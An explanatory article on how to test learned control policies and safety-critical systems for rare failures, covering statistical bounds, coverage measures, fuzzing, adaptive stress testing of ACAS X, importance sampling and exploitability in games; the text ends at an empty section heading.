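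The time needed depends on the size of the fleet. At the same speed, 3,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in five months, and companies can now draw on recorded safety figures from cars already in service. But a developer who needs the evidence before release cannot get it from a fleet already carrying passengers. The human benchmark also fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and Kalra and Paddock note that treating it as uncertain would further increase the number of miles needed.

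Their formula assumes that nothing is known about the car beforehand, which some safety researchers consider unrealistic. One contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on a system-safety mailing list, argues that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions, so it is better to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had.

Prior evidence can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose earlier analysis had left only two possibilities, equally likely: a policy either never fails or fails once in 100,000 episodes. After 300,000 episodes without a failure, the probability of the worse case drops to about 5%, so a tenth of the three million episodes would be enough. But this works only if the analysis was right to rule out everything in between. A policy that fails once in 500,000 episodes would pass the same test 55% of the time. *Autonomous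 Vehicle Safety* acknowledges this limit, stating that strong claims remain hard to prove and depend heavily on prior confidence.

### Which assumptions fail against an opponent?

The $3/p$ rule assumes that the episodes are independent and come from the same range of conditions as real use, that the policy does not change, and that the oracle detects every failure.

Even without an opponent, test runs may not be independent. A thousand flights on one calm afternoon share the same weather, so they provide much less evidence than a thousand flights on different days. Copies of a policy also share the same weaknesses. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training may all fail in the same way, possibly at the same time. A failure rate of one in a million per vehicle could then mean that a whole fleet fails together on one unusual day.

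An opponent breaks the assumption about conditions, because the opponent chooses them. Let $q(c)$ be the share of test episodes with condition $c$, and $p(c)$ the policy's failure rate under that condition. The average failure rate in testing is

$$\bar{p} = \sum_c q(c)\,p(c), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p(c) \leq \frac{\bar{p}}{q(c)}.$$

Suppose testing has shown that $\bar{p}$ is at most one in a million. For a condition that occurs in one test out of ten, the failure rate is then at most one in 100,000. For a condition that occurs in one test out of ten million, the formula gives an upper limit of 10. This limit is useless because no probability can exceed 1, and the policy could have passed testing even if it fails every time under that condition.

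In the toy drone example, random gusts make the delivery drone run out of charge on only 1.6% of direct flights. But a rival drone that gets in its way on the first three moves has the same effect as three gusts, so the delivery drone runs out of charge every time.

Independence also fails, because an opponent who finds a weakness can use it again in the next episode. Freezing the policy keeps the third assumption true, but it also lets the opponent study a policy that does not change. If the developers retrain the policy to remove the weakness, the earlier test results no longer apply. The $3/p$ rule remains valid for ordinary use against a known mix of opponents, but it does not bound the failure rate against an opponent who is searching for weaknesses.

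### What if the required failure rate is one in a billion?

Aircraft engineers faced the same problem long before learned policies. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers flight software that may fail with a probability of no more than $10^{-9}$ in a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for about $10^{10}$ hours between failures on average. Observing even one failure, which is very little data, would take an average of 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

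They also checked whether engineers could predict a program's final reliability from how quickly it improves as they remove bugs. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six recorded stages of debugging. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement once engineers had removed 23 bugs. But the last of these would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take an average of 340,000 years.

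Redundancy (running several separately written programs and taking a vote) does not avoid the problem either. Two programs that each fail once in 100,000 missions would fail together once in ten billion, but only if their failures are independent. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot confirm independence at these failure rates. Independence would be especially doubtful for two policies trained in the same simulator.

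Their argument has an exception for systems that act rarely and that testers can run quickly. If a system handles $K$ inputs per hour in a mission of $t$ hours, each input takes time $R$ to test and the mission may fail with probability $P$, the expected testing time until a failure is about

$$D \approx \frac{R\,K\,t}{P}.$$

With a tenth of a second per test and the same requirement, a system that acts ten times a second needs 1.14 million years of testing. One that acts once an hour needs about 32 years, and one that acts once a day needs 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli thought the shorter times were of little help for real-time control, because slower systems usually do more computation per input. The formula also assumes that each input has the same, independent chance of causing a failure. Decisions within an episode are not independent, so it is safer to count whole episodes for a learned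 policy.

Fast simulation makes the number of tests less of an obstacle than it was in 1993. Demonstrating a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ per mission requires three billion ten-hour missions without a failure. Ten thousand computers, each running a thousand times faster than real time, could run these in about four months. The main weakness is then that the simulator may omit real hazards. If it leaves out one that destroys one aircraft in every ten million missions, the true failure rate is at least a hundred times the limit, and none of the simulated missions will reveal it.

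*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but accepts that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult. Sparrow and colleagues point out that defence officials working with explosives and other energetic materials accept, based on analysis, that the chance of a catastrophe is below one in a million or one in ten million, because testing could not establish it. They recommend a similar approach for autonomous systems, using a written argument that draws on all the available evidence.

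### Can a designed experiment choose better test points?

Engineers usually plan their tests of a physical system rather than choosing them at random. They use design of experiments, a family of statistical methods for learning as much as possible from few runs. For the drone, they might choose five wind speeds, five parcel weights and five temperatures, fly some or all of the 125 combinations, and fit a smooth surface to the results to predict performance between the tested combinations.

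The Department of Defense guidebook warns that designed experiments assume that performance is continuous between test points and that the variation at those points reasonably indicates the errors between them. Neither assumption necessarily holds for a machine-learning model, so designed experiments tend to make such a system look more predictable than it is and can miss its worst behavior.

Suppose the drone fails only when every factor is within a narrow band that covers 2% of its range. If each factor is tested at five settings, each in the middle of a fifth of the range, five tests of a single factor have about a 10% chance of hitting the band. With two factors, 25 tests have a 1% chance of finding the failure, and with three, 125 tests have a 0.1% chance. Adding factors therefore requires more tests and still makes the failure less likely to be found. Random sampling with the same number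 of tests would do no better, but a surface fitted to the grid results can make the untested gaps look safe when they are not.

Such a small region hardly affects average performance if conditions vary evenly, so the guidebook calls for separate tests of average and worst-case performance. A designed experiment may be adequate for the average, but for the worst case the guidebook recommends sequential methods, in which each result guides the choice of the next test.

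Engineers usually know where to expect trouble with an aircraft. Its performance changes slowly within a range of speeds and altitudes, and physics explains why it changes abruptly near the speed of sound. According to the guidebook, most machine-learning models have no comparable theory, and they can fail intermittently throughout the range of conditions instead of at its edges. A model may also be so sensitive to tiny changes in input that testers cannot recreate the original conditions exactly enough to reproduce a failure.

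### Why not just sample from real conditions?

Random sampling does not require an assumption of smoothness, but the tester has to know which conditions to sample and how often each one occurs. Sparrow and colleagues argue that for autonomous systems these distributions are probably unknown, even without an adversary. The relevant state includes the machine's memory, mission, surroundings and current inputs. If the system keeps learning, even the states it could reach are hard to predict.

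A small error in the assumed distribution can greatly change the estimated failure rate. Doubling the toy drone's chance of a gust made it fail about six times as often, so a tester who sampled thousands of flights at the lower chance would get a precise but wrong estimate if the higher one were correct. Importance sampling, which tests dangerous conditions more often and then corrects for the oversampling, still requires the tester to know how often those conditions occur in use.

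I would not read this argument as a case against sampling altogether.

Operators can log the wind, loads and traffic that a system encounters. Testing on samples from those logs gives a fair estimate of how the system will perform in similar conditions, but not in a new city, a new season or a use that nobody has logged.

### Do coverage measures help?

Testers cannot try everything, so they want a measure of how much they have tried. In ordinary software testing, this is often the share of the program's lines that the tests have run. This measure works poorly for a neural network because nearly every input runs the same lines, so researchers have proposed several replacements.

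The simplest measure of coverage counts combinations of scenario settings. With twelve settings of ten values each, there are $10^{12}$ full combinations but only 6,600 pairs of values. Each test includes 66 pairs, so covering them all takes at least 100 tests, and somewhat more in practice. Tests that cover every pair can still miss a failure that needs a strong gust, a heavy parcel and a weak battery together. Covering every combination of three values takes at least 1,000 tests. The settings also describe only how an episode begins, and the policy's own actions determine much of what follows.

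Other measures count the states that the policy visits. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) divides each state variable into 5, 10 or 100 bins and counts the cells that the tests reach. The score depends heavily on the number of bins. A million episodes of a thousand steps visit at most a billion states. For a drone with twelve state variables, those visits could in principle fill all 244 million cells of a five-bin grid, but at most one in $10^{15}$ cells of a 100-bin grid. A coverage percentage therefore means little unless the tester also reports the number of bins.

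*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) surveys many coverage measures. One checks whether tests reach the boundaries of the state space, which helps less if failures are scattered through the middle. Another divides the number of state-action pairs tested by the number possible. Tests of a frozen policy that always picks the same action in a given state can cover only one pair per state, so with five possible actions the score cannot exceed 20%. A third counts pairs or larger combinations of state variables, much like the count for scenario settings.

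Testers can also measure coverage inside the network. Neuron coverage is the share of units that at least one test activates above a chosen level. For networks with memory, a related measure divides the range of each memory cell into intervals and counts how many the tests reach. These measures don't require a grid over the environment's states, but activating every unit once leaves most combinations untried. A thousand units that are each either on or off have about $10^{301}$ combinations, and a new pattern of activity does not necessarily correspond to a new kind of mistake.

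Higher coverage helps find faults only if it leads testers to failures they would otherwise miss. MDPFuzz, a tool that Pang and colleagues introduced in 2022, alters earlier test cases to make new ones and uses a statistical model of the states seen so far to favor tests that produce something unfamiliar. Pang and colleagues compared twelve-hour runs with and without this coverage guidance and concluded that it helped. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) repeated the comparison and also tried different settings for the coverage model, but found that the version without guidance exposed more faults in most cases.

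This is evidence against one coverage model, and another might do better. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* reports the best overall state coverage among the methods it compared. It counts crashes and distinct types of crash separately, which is sensible because coverage is not a substitute for either. Comparisons also have to account for the number of tests. A larger test suite usually has higher coverage and finds more faults, so coverage and fault detection can look related even if higher coverage does not help find faults.

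Coverage is more dependable for finding gaps in a test plan. If no test has combined a nearly empty battery with a strong headwind, counting the pairs of conditions tested will show that, and the tester can add that flight whatever the overall score.

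## How do testers search for failures instead of sampling at random?

Most episodes in random testing cover situations the policy handles well. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested a policy that keeps a simulated humanoid robot standing. The robot fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so a tester who ran 10,000 had a 91% chance of seeing no falls. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the tester would have to run more than 300,000 episodes, which is more than it took to train the policy.

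Testers can instead search for failures, using earlier results or knowledge of the task to choose the next test. A good search finds failures in far fewer runs than random sampling. But testers using this method deliberately choose unusual conditions, so the number of failures they find does not show how often the policy would fail in use.

### A second learner that chooses the disturbances

In adaptive stress testing, the policy under test stays frozen while a second reinforcement learner controls the disturbances around it, such as gusts or the movements of other aircraft. Almost any policy fails if the disturbances are bad enough. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore look for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure:

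$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_T \in E$$

Here $x_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$, $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ is how likely it is in state $s_t$, and $E$ is the set of failure states. The second learner's reward turns this into a task it can learn:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the episode ends in failure} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

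Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely failing episode gets the highest total reward. The bonus $R_E$ must be large enough that any failure scores higher than a near miss. The miss distance $d$ measures how far a safe episode was from failing, which gives the learner something to improve before it finds its first failure. For the delivery drone, $d$ could be the charge left on landing.

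On the drone's direct route, the search would return a sequence of three gusts and three still moves, because replacing a still move with a fourth gust makes the sequence nine times less likely. Each such sequence has a probability of $0.1^3 \times 0.9^3$, or 0.07%. The total failure rate is 1.6% because the three gusts can occur in 20 possible orders and some flights have more gusts. The single most likely failure therefore accounts for less than a twentieth of the total rate.

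### Stress testing ACAS X

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing it. ACAS X tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers computed its rules from a mathematical model of encounters instead of training them by trial and error, but the method works either way because testers only need to be able to run the system.

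The prototype was a compiled program whose internal state the testers could not see, so they had the second learner choose random seeds instead of directly choosing disturbances. Each seed fixes the simulator's random draws for one step, and replaying the same seeds returns the simulator to the same state. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) adds that using seeds avoids having to control the simulator's sensor, aircraft and pilot models one by one.

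The search builds a tree of seed sequences. At each known point $s$, it usually follows the seed $x$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,x) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,x)}},$$

where $Q$ is the average return of earlier runs through that seed and $N$ counts visits. The square-root term favors seeds that the search has rarely tried, and $c$ sets how strongly. When the run leaves the known part of the tree, the search adds a new point, finishes the encounter with random seeds and updates the averages along the path. There are far too many seeds to try them all, so the search also limits how many it considers at each point. With Lee and colleagues' settings, that is about 25 after 100 visits.

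A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found a failure in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, using 2,000 simulated runs for each, and in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In a separate comparison, random simulation with the same computing time found none.

The 18% comes from encounters that began in positions likely to lead to a conflict, and the search then picked the least helpful pilot behavior it could find, so the figure is not a failure rate for ordinary flight. Many of the failures involved pilots turning unusually hard or briefly maneuvering against the system's advice. Designers could prevent some of these failures by having the system intervene earlier, but it would then give more unnecessary alerts in ordinary flight.

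A more important failure involved three aircraft. The aircraft agree in pairs on which will climb and which will descend, and in rare cases all three receive conflicting messages. The system then assigned all three the same climb rate, so they drew closer without separating vertically. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

Lee and colleagues also compared ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was to replace. They ran two simulators on the same seeds and rewarded the search when one system failed and the other did not. From 2,700 encounters, they found 28 near collisions that happened only with ACAS X and 39 that happened only with TCAS. In some of the ACAS X cases, TCAS avoided the conflict by alerting the pilots earlier.

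These counts show where each system is weak, but the evidence on overall safety came from random simulation. In one set of 75 million simulated encounters, the probability of a near collision was 4.4 in 10,000 with TCAS and 3.6 in 10,000 with ACAS X, a reduction of 17%.

### Altering tests that came close to failing

Fuzzing comes from ordinary software testing, where testers feed a program huge numbers of altered inputs to see what crashes it. MDPFuzz, the tool whose coverage guidance turned out not to help, applies the idea to a policy's starting states. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* sets out the procedure:

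1. Draw a pool of random starting states. Run the policy from each one and from a slightly altered copy, and record the difference between the two returns as the state's sensitivity.
2. Pick a state from the pool, favoring sensitive ones, and alter it.
3. Run the policy from the altered state and record any failure.
4. If the policy passes, add the altered state to the pool when its return was lower than the original's or when the run looked unfamiliar.

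The last condition is the coverage guidance. MDPFuzz judges familiarity with two statistical models, one for single states and one for pairs of successive states, and combines them as

$$d = p(s_0)\prod_{t} \frac{p(s_t, s_{t+1})}{p(s_t)}.$$

A low $d$ means the run looks unlike earlier ones. The replication ran MDPFuzz with and without this calculation for 5,000 tests on each of seven tasks. The version without it found at least as many failures on every task, with 175% more on an aircraft collision-avoidance task and 33% more in the city-driving simulator CARLA. On every task except CARLA, MDPFuzz spent longer computing coverage than running the policy.

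The replicators noticed that most values of $d$ were close to zero or infinity, which tends to happen with a product over hundreds of steps. Over 300 steps, factors of 1.1 multiply to more than $10^{12}$, and factors of 0.9 multiply to about $10^{-14}$. The measure may therefore barely distinguish a slightly unusual run from a very unusual one.

Bugs help explain why the original experiments favored coverage guidance. In a navigation task with several agents, the code stored each episode's final state in the pool instead of its initial state, so later tests began where an episode had ended. The replicators also found that guidance helped when they ran the code with this bug, but after they fixed the code, the simpler version without guidance did better.

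Both versions beat random testing on six of the seven tasks. The exception was a lunar lander whose policy failed under about 0.5% of starting conditions. Altering earlier tests gave no advantage over random testing there, even though four million evenly spaced tests showed that the failures were clustered, which should have made them easier for a search to find.

Evolutionary search works with a population of tests at once. In STARLA, the method described in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), the population consists of complete episodes, some of which failed. The search joins parts of different episodes and mutates episodes by changing about one step in each. A learned model estimates which of the resulting episodes are likely to be faulty, and the search favors those while keeping the population varied. A joined episode may be impossible, so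 the tester has to run it before counting it as a failure. STARLA also needs the policy's training data, as *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* points out, and an outside tester may not have it.

### Predicting which tests will fail

MDPFuzz has to run the simulator for every test it considers. A surrogate model predicts the outcome with less computation, so the tester runs only the tests that seem most likely to reveal a failure.

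A good policy fails too rarely to provide enough data to train a model that predicts failures. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained the model on data from earlier versions of the same policy, which failed more often. The training records already contained each episode's starting conditions, stage of training and outcome. To test the final policy, they drew a batch of random starting conditions, ran the policy from the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this until the policy failed.

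In the median case, the method found an episode in which the humanoid fell after 33 episodes, compared with 110,000 for random testing. In a driving simulator, it found a crash after 5 episodes instead of 1,000. For the humanoid, training the predictor took 70 minutes and the search took another six, whereas random testing would have taken 77 hours on average.

This approach depends on earlier versions of the policy failing in ways related to the final policy's failures. Uesato and colleagues also tried replaying the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. This often worked well, but it found no failures for one humanoid policy, because the policy had learned to handle those conditions without becoming safe in others.

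Later surrogates kept the same basic design, predicting a pass or fail directly from the test's settings. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DREAMTEST*, instead learn a world model, a network that predicts how an episode unfolds step by step. They train it on the policy's own training log, including its observations and actions. Given new settings, such as a road layout, the model generates $K$ imagined episodes and scores the settings as

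$$s(c) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_t e_{k,t}\,\hat{y}_{k,t}.$$

Here $e_{k,t}$ is the predicted probability that imagined episode $k$ ends at step $t$, and $\hat{y}_{k,t}$ is a prediction of whether that ending would be a failure. The score is useful for ranking tests but not reliable as a probability, partly because Xu and colleagues deliberately trained the model on more failures than normal.

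One study compared DreamTest with earlier surrogates on a parking task, a humanoid and DonkeyCar, a simulated car that steers from camera images. Each method could propose 50 tests. With ten models combined and the best search for each task, DreamTest found an average of 14.5 new failures on parking, against 11.2 for the best competitor, 21.5 against 17.6 on the humanoid, and 12.2 against 6.8 on DonkeyCar. The humanoid difference could be due to chance. Random testing and MDPFuzz each averaged fewer than one new failure on parking and DonkeyCar, and at most four on the humanoid.

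Imagining the whole episode helped most when failure depended on events during the episode. Xu and colleagues measured how well the model ranked failing tests above passing ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Without the imagined episodes, the score on DonkeyCar fell from 0.39 to 0.18. The score hardly changed on the humanoid, probably because the robot's initial posture largely determines whether it will fall.

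### Old failures that look like new ones

Training logs can also distort the evaluation of a search method. A log records what happened while the policy was still learning, and the final policy may behave differently when started under the same conditions. When Xu and colleagues reran the logged tests with the final policy, 2.0% of the results changed on parking, 7.9% on the humanoid and 10.0% on DonkeyCar.

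Even the 2% of parking results that changed were a serious problem, because failures there were so rare. Of those 91 results, 71 were recorded failures that the final policy passed, about 60% of all the recorded failures in the set. The failure rate fell from 2.6% to 1.4%. A surrogate that matched the old labels perfectly would have been wrong about most of the failures it predicted.

Searches that start from recorded failures can also find the same ones again. On DonkeyCar, one evolutionary search guided by DreamTest produced an average of 36.8 failures in 50 tests, but 33.0 were exact copies of failures already in the log and 3.8 were new. Using the same world models to rank a fresh pool of random candidates gave 12.2 new failures.

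Even after exact copies are removed, a tiny change to a known failure still counts as new, so Xu and colleagues grouped failures by how the car or robot moved. The 3.8 new failures from the evolutionary search covered about one group on average, while the 12.2 from ranking covered nearly five.

### Which search finds the most?

Two other studies from 2026 compared search methods with random testing and got quite different results. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues gave five methods and random testing 12 hours each on three tasks. They counted a failure only if a second, independently trained policy could pass the same test, which excludes impossible situations. The table shows averages for a two-legged walking robot and for driving in CARLA.

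| Method | Crashes, walking robot | Crashes, CARLA | Kinds of crash, CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz, updated version | 11,945 | 291 | 2.0 |
| Random testing | 8,026 | 157 | 6.2 |
| QDFuzz | 7,330 | 195 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 1,050 | 188 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 1,000 | 140 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 97 | 77 | 8.4 |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes, but in CARLA they were nearly all alike. Random testing did better than most of the specialised methods on the walking robot, largely because it spent no time on calculations between tests. Different methods also found crashes from almost entirely different starting conditions, so a tester would learn more by combining several than by running the best one for longer. The CARLA figures are uncertain because MDPFuzz's count varied by more than half its average across the five repetitions.

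The policies in that study failed fairly often under random testing, 1.6% of the time on the walking robot and 7.2% in CARLA. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) chose policies that failed in fewer than 0.3% of random tests and measured how long it took to find the first failure.

Prior random testing uses a person's knowledge of what makes the task hard. For example, a stronger initial push makes a lunar lander harder to land. The method starts with the hardest settings and places each new test in a large gap between earlier ones. The wide spacing matters because a policy can succeed in a hard situation and fail in an easier one, as Eniser and colleagues' relaxation tests showed.

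| Task | Tests to first failure, prior random testing | Random testing | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 63 | 492 | 2,341 |
| Lunar Lander | 70 | 533 | 616 |
| Humanoid | 525 | 1,261 | 1,268 |
| Mountain Car | 444 | 2,177 | 96 |

The fuzzer MDPFuzz did worse than random testing on Cart Pole, where the policy must balance a pole on a moving cart. The policy earns a point for each step that the pole stays up, so every passing test scores 500, and the reward doesn't show which passes were close to failing. In Mountain Car, a car must climb a hill within 200 steps and loses a point at each step, so slower successes score lower, and the fuzzer can use the lower scores to guide its search toward failures.

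This probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. A fuzzer that looks for falling rewards is useful when the reward shows how close the policy came to failing, or when failures are common enough to find quickly. For a policy that almost always earns the maximum reward, a person's knowledge of the hard cases can be more useful. But with prior random testing, people may misjudge which cases are hard for the policy.

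Most searches also produce tests for one particular policy, although developers often train several. Betten and colleagues select tests that are useful for many. They run each candidate test on $m$ different policies and define its difficulty as the share that fail, or zero if all of them fail:

$$\text{difficulty}(x) = \mathbf{1}[\text{at least one policy passes}] \times \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} O(x, \pi_j)$$

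With five policies, the highest possible difficulty is 0.8. The method then groups the tests by how the policies behaved and keeps only the hardest test in each group. The resulting suites exposed more weaknesses across policies than suites chosen with a single policy. Each candidate test requires $m$ runs instead of one, but developers can reuse the suite on every later version.

### Can a search estimate how often failures happen?

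To estimate a rate, the tester has to know how much more often the search produced each condition than real use would. Importance sampling makes this correction by giving every run a weight:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,c_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if run $i$ failed and 0 otherwise, $p(x_i)$ is the probability of its conditions in real use, and $q(x_i)$ is their probability in the test.

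Suppose a policy fails only when two independent disturbances occur together, each with a probability of 0.001. The failure rate is one in a million. If the tester makes each disturbance occur half the time, a quarter of the runs fail. Each failed run has a weight of $(0.001/0.5)^2 = 0.000004$, so the estimate averages

$$0.25 \times 0.000004 = 0.000001,$$

which is the true rate. With 1,000 runs, the standard error is about 5.5% of that rate. Random testing would need about 333 million runs to be as precise.

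Suppose a third disturbance, with a probability of one in 100,000, causes a failure by itself. The true rate is then about 11 in a million. If the tester does not know about this disturbance and the test never produces it, more runs will make the estimate look more precise, but it will stay at one in a million, eleven times too low.

The formula is unbiased only if the test can produce every condition under which the policy may fail. Even then, the estimate from a single test can be far off. If the third disturbance can occur but the tester leaves it at its natural rate, 99% of 1,000-run tests will never include it and will still give an estimate of about one in a million. In the remaining 1%, a single failed run may have a weight of about 4 and raise the estimate to 0.4%, which is hundreds of times too high. The average over many tests would be correct, but a tester usually runs only one.

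Uesato and colleagues used their failure predictor to decide how often to test each starting condition. If the predictor $f(x)$ were exact, the most efficient choice would be

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}.$$

The tester draws a random starting condition, keeps it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, and weights the results to correct for this selection. Estimating the failure rate this way to within a factor of three, 95% of the time, took 750 runs instead of 11,000 for the driving policy, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid.

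Those 14-fold and 34-fold savings are large, but far below the 198-fold and 3,100-fold savings for finding one failure. Estimating the failure rate is harder because it requires accounting for every kind of failure that contributes much to the rate. Uesato and colleagues warn that a predictor that misses some of these will often make the estimate too low. They suggest running ordinary random tests alongside as a safeguard, and using those results if they include several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing.

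Better estimates can also help developers choose between policies. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy, random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. With importance sampling, they could choose a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would pick on average.

### What does it mean if the search finds nothing?

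The ACAS X search found no near collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters. Lee and colleagues say they cannot tell whether a near collision was impossible in those encounters or the search missed one. The $3/p$ rule does not apply because the search did not draw its runs from the conditions of real use. Finding no near collision therefore does not put an upper limit on the failure rate, even though the search's runs may have been much more likely than random ones to expose a fault.

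A search that finds nothing is evidence that no failure exists, if the tester knows how likely the search is to find a failure that does exist. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a policy has a serious failure, and the search would find such a failure 80% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the policy has one drops to about 17%. The tester could estimate the search's detection rate by running it on policies with known faults, but unknown faults may be harder to find. Formal proof can rule out failures within a mathematical model, though usually only for a simplified system.

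The results of every search also depend on its simulator. Lee and colleagues assumed perfect sensors and pilots who always followed the system's instructions after a fixed delay of three or five seconds, so their search could not find a near collision caused by a faulty altitude reading or by a pilot who ignored an instruction. The simulator also left out the early traffic warnings that pilots receive, so some of the sudden maneuvers the search found are even rarer in reality than the model predicts.

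A surrogate can also cause the tester to miss failures, because the tester skips any test the surrogate wrongly predicts will pass. It adds no false failures as long as the tester confirms each predicted failure in the simulator. But the simulator can also miss real failures or produce false ones, and its errors affect estimates too. If each of the two disturbances in the earlier example has a true probability of 0.002 but the simulator uses 0.001, the true failure rate is four in a million, and importance sampling will keep giving one in a million however many runs the tester adds.

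## What do games show about testing against an opponent who adapts?

Games are convenient for studying opponents who adapt, because the rules determine who won and a test opponent can play against a frozen policy thousands of times with few resources.

### Best response and exploitability

Take a game with two players in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The best response to a policy $\pi_1$ is the opposing policy that leaves it with the lowest expected return:

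$$b(\pi_1) = \arg\min_{\pi_2} J_1(\pi_1, \pi_2)$$

The players are at an equilibrium when neither can do better by changing policy alone. The first player's expected return at equilibrium is the value of the game, $v_1^*$. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, measure how far a best response can push a policy below that value:

$$\text{Expl}(\pi_1) = v_1^* - J_1(\pi_1, b(\pi_1)) \geq 0$$

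In games where one seat has an advantage, they average this over both seats.

In rock-paper-scissors, count a win as 1 point, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. The value of the game is 0, and playing each move a third of the time guarantees it. Now suppose a player chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. Against an opponent who chooses uniformly, this player wins as often as they lose and breaks even. Against an opponent who always plays paper, the player wins with scissors, ties with paper and loses with rock:

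$$J_1 = 0.3 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 + 0.4 \times (-1) = -0.1$$

An opponent who always played rock would gain nothing, and one who always played scissors would lose 0.1 points a game. The best response is therefore to always play paper, which gains 0.1 points a game, so the player's exploitability is 0.1. A million games against the uniform opponent would not reveal this weakness. Even against an opponent who always plays paper, it takes about 540 games to have an 80% chance of detecting the loss, because single results vary by much more than 0.1 points.

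A best response usually has weaknesses of its own. Always playing paper loses every game to scissors, so its exploitability is 1, ten times that of the player it beats. The uniform player, which plays the equilibrium strategy, cannot lose on average to anyone, but it only breaks even against someone who always plays rock, whereas paper would win every game. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) calls the most an equilibrium player can give up in this way the best-response gain.

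### Why do win rates and Elo ratings miss it?

Elo ratings, which began in chess, give each player one number. The expected score of player A against player B, counting a draw as half a win, depends only on the difference between their ratings:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

If A's rating is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, the formula always makes A the favorite against C. But with some strategies, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Suppose one player always plays rock, another always plays paper and a third always plays scissors. Each always beats one opponent and always loses to the other, so all three get the same rating. The formula then predicts an even match between any two of them, though the same player will win every time.

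The player who favors rock gets that rating too. They break even with the rock player, lose 0.1 points a game to the paper player and win 0.1 from the scissors player, which averages to zero, like the uniform player's results. If a second scissors player joined the pool, the player who favors rock would rate above the uniform player, despite being more exploitable. Timbers and colleagues warn that the order of a ranking can depend in this way on who is in the pool.

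They also measured how misleading head-to-head play can be. In Leduc poker, a version of poker small enough to solve exactly, a learned policy lost 0.72 points a game to a program that played close to equilibrium. A best response to the learned policy would have won about 2.4 points a game, which made the policy slightly more exploitable than one that chose its actions at random.

Some newer ratings allow for circles, as in rock, paper, scissors, where each strategy beats one and loses to another. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used one of these, AlphaRank, to compare programs in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*. AlphaRank models a population that keeps switching to strategies that beat its current one, and ranks each strategy by the share of time the population spends on it. Rock, paper and scissors get a third each. Like Elo, though, AlphaRank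 covers only the players in the pool, and no way of combining their results will reveal a weakness that none of them has found.

### Poker programs and the player who always folds

Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker in which players may bet any number of their chips, has more than $10^{160}$ decision points, far too many to compute an exact best response. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) instead used a simple attacker with access to the strategy of the program it was playing. After each of the program's actions, the attacker updated the probability of every hand the program might hold. It then chose the action with the highest expected winnings, assuming that both players would only check or call from then on.

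In the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, the top three programs' matches with each other were decided by less than 0.024 big blinds a hand. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand.) Lisý and Bowling tested two of those programs and two older competition programs against an attacker that won more than 3.18 big blinds a hand from each. Their worst-case losses are therefore at least four times those of a player who folds every hand. Such a player loses 0.75 big blinds a hand, giving up one big blind on half the hands and half a big blind on the rest.

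Act1, the least exploitable of the four, lost to Slumbot, another of the four, in the competition. Low exploitability does not guarantee winning matches. A program that always folds can be less exploitable than a stronger program and still lose to it. Timbers and colleagues make the same point about chess. A strong program with one losing line and a program that always resigns are both maximally exploitable, although the first is clearly the better player. They suggest also measuring how much training an attacker needs before it can win.

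### Opponents trained to beat one policy

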